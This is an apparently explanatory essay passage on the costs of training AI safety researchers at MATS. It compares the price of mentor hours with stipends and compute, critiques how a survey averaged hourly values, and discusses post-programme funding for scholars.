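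Even a place in Anthropic's programme does not normally solve this. Pilot fellows could use only open models and public interfaces, and according to the 2026 advertisement, fellows would primarily use external infrastructure. Two fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, worked under these conditions with two Anthropic researchers as mentors. They released software that draws attribution graphs, which partly reveal the steps a model took to reach an answer. Other researchers can now trace these steps in the models the software supports.

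Trainees rarely need private models to learn interpretability research, since they can practise choosing problems and ruling out explanations on open models. Outsiders can't answer some questions without access to private models, and more compute would not change that.

### The price of a mentor's hour

The winter 2023–24 survey puts a price on mentor time. Rocket and colleagues calculated that mentors valued an hour at $690 on average. At the median of two hours a week per scholar, and with that winter's stipend and the compute budget of early 2026, one scholar's week comes to:

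- Mentor time: 2 hours × $690 = $1,380
- Stipend: 40 hours × $30 = $1,200
- Compute: $1,000

The $690 figure comes from the survey on research managers, in which about 15 mentors from all research areas put a grant value on their manager's help and estimated how many hours they had gained from it. MATS calculated the value per hour only for mentors who had gained time.

MATS does not explain how it calculated its hourly values, but it seems to have worked out a rate for each person and averaged the rates. Scholars valued the managers' help at $95,810 in total and gained about 1,200 hours, which is $80 an hour, yet MATS reports $160. Averaging individual rates gives a lot of weight to people who gained few hours. Suppose one mentor gains one hour and another gains ten, and both value the help at $3,000. Their rates of $3,000 and $300 average $1,650, but dividing their total of $6,000 by 11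 hours gives $545. The method makes little difference for the actual mentors, since dividing their total of $88,000 by 130 hours gives $677 an hour.

A more serious problem is that the grant had to match everything the manager did for the mentor, so part of the $690 probably pays for things other than time. As a rough check, Anthropic advertised a salary of $340,000 to $425,000 for an interpretability manager in January 2026, or $170 to $213 an hour for a 2,000-hour year, not counting shares or benefits.

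The comparison also mixes two kinds of price. The $690 is what mentors thought an hour was worth, while the $30 is what scholars were paid. If the scholar's time were priced the same way as the mentor's, at $160 an hour, her 40 hours would come to $6,400 and the mentor's share would look small.

The figures also come from different years. Under the winter 2027 terms, a technical scholar's week would include $1,600 of stipend, up to $4,000 of compute and $690 of mentor time, assuming the promised minimum of one hour and the old value of $690 an hour. Mentor time has gone from the largest of the three to the smallest, mainly because the other terms changed. The figures support only a rough estimate that each input costs between several hundred and a few thousand dollars a week.

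### Why similar prices do not mean similar supply

Suppose a donor wants to add ten technical scholars to the winter 2027 cohort, each with two hours of supervision a week for 12 weeks:

- Stipends: 10 × $19,200 = $192,000
- Compute: up to 10 × $48,000 = $480,000
- Mentor time: 10 × 2 × 12 = 240 hours, worth $165,600 at $690 an hour

Mentor time is the cheapest item and probably the hardest to get. MATS can rent processors within days, and it can fill ten places from its waiting list if the list is like the one for summer 2026. The 240 hours of mentoring have to come from people who can judge the projects, most of whom have full-time jobs. The mentoring would take half of one researcher's working week, or two more hours a week from each of ten mentors.

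The price of mentor time would also rise as the donor bought more. The median mentor in the survey gained only four hours in ten weeks, so the $690 figure is weak evidence for the price of larger amounts. A mentor might give up one hour of her own research for $690 but want several times as much for the tenth, because by then she is neglecting her job. Renting processors for ten more scholars would hardly change the price of each processor. Mentor hours are also less interchangeable than GPU-hours, because a scholar needs a mentor who knows her area.

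The number of mentor hours can still increase. More people have volunteered to mentor at MATS than it accepted, and a donor could pay for a researcher to take a few months away from her usual work to mentor. But finding and vetting a new mentor takes longer than renting a processor, and training a mentor takes years.

### Money after the programme

A scholar can also run out of money after the research phase, when she is ready to test her own judgement on a second project. In winter 2023–24, MATS considered outside funding when deciding who could stay for an extension. The main source was the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on reducing catastrophic risks. According to Rocket and colleagues, 42 scholars applied to it for the extension and 30 succeeded. Another five already had grants they could use, so at least 35 had money to continue.

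MATS accepted 36 of the 50 people who applied for the extension, turned down 12 and had two decisions pending. The fund had also turned down 12. These may not have been the same people, but the matching totals are some evidence that a grant often decided who could stay. They don't prove that good scholars were short of money, because MATS treated a grant partly as an outside opinion on the research, and both could have rejected a weak project.

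Scholars named funding as an obstacle to a career in AI safety more often at the end of the programme than at the start, even though 71 per cent of applicants to the fund got a grant. By the end it was the second most common obstacle, after a lack of publications. Rocket and colleagues were not surprised, because scholars had just received a stipend when they first answered. They also suspected that fewer mentors had hired their scholars straight after the programme than in the previous summer, when funding had become less of an obstacle. Some scholars may also have filled in the second survey before they heard from the fund, and a four-month grant only postpones the need for more funding.

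At the start, 69 per cent of these scholars felt unconfident about submitting a proposal, but by the end 82 per cent felt confident, so writing proposals was not what held them back. Lack of mentorship was among the obstacles that shrank most, as one would expect after ten weeks with a mentor. The next problem for many was how to pay for more research.

By 2026, MATS had largely removed this problem for the first six to 12 months. MATS itself now arranges the stipend, housing and compute for the extension, so scholars no longer need an outside grant. In winter 2027, the extension stipend will be $7,680 a month, a fifth more than in the main programme.

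The winter 2026 scholar thought the extension was meant to keep people who had finished the programme from taking the first well-paid job that came along to pay the rent, even if the job was making AI systems more capable. A scholar who stays for the full year gets about $100,000 in stipends if MATS counts four weeks to a month here too, or $92,000 if it pays by the calendar month. After that, she needs a job or a grant. MATS reports that 75 per cent of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security, but it does not say how many of the rest left because they could not find funding.
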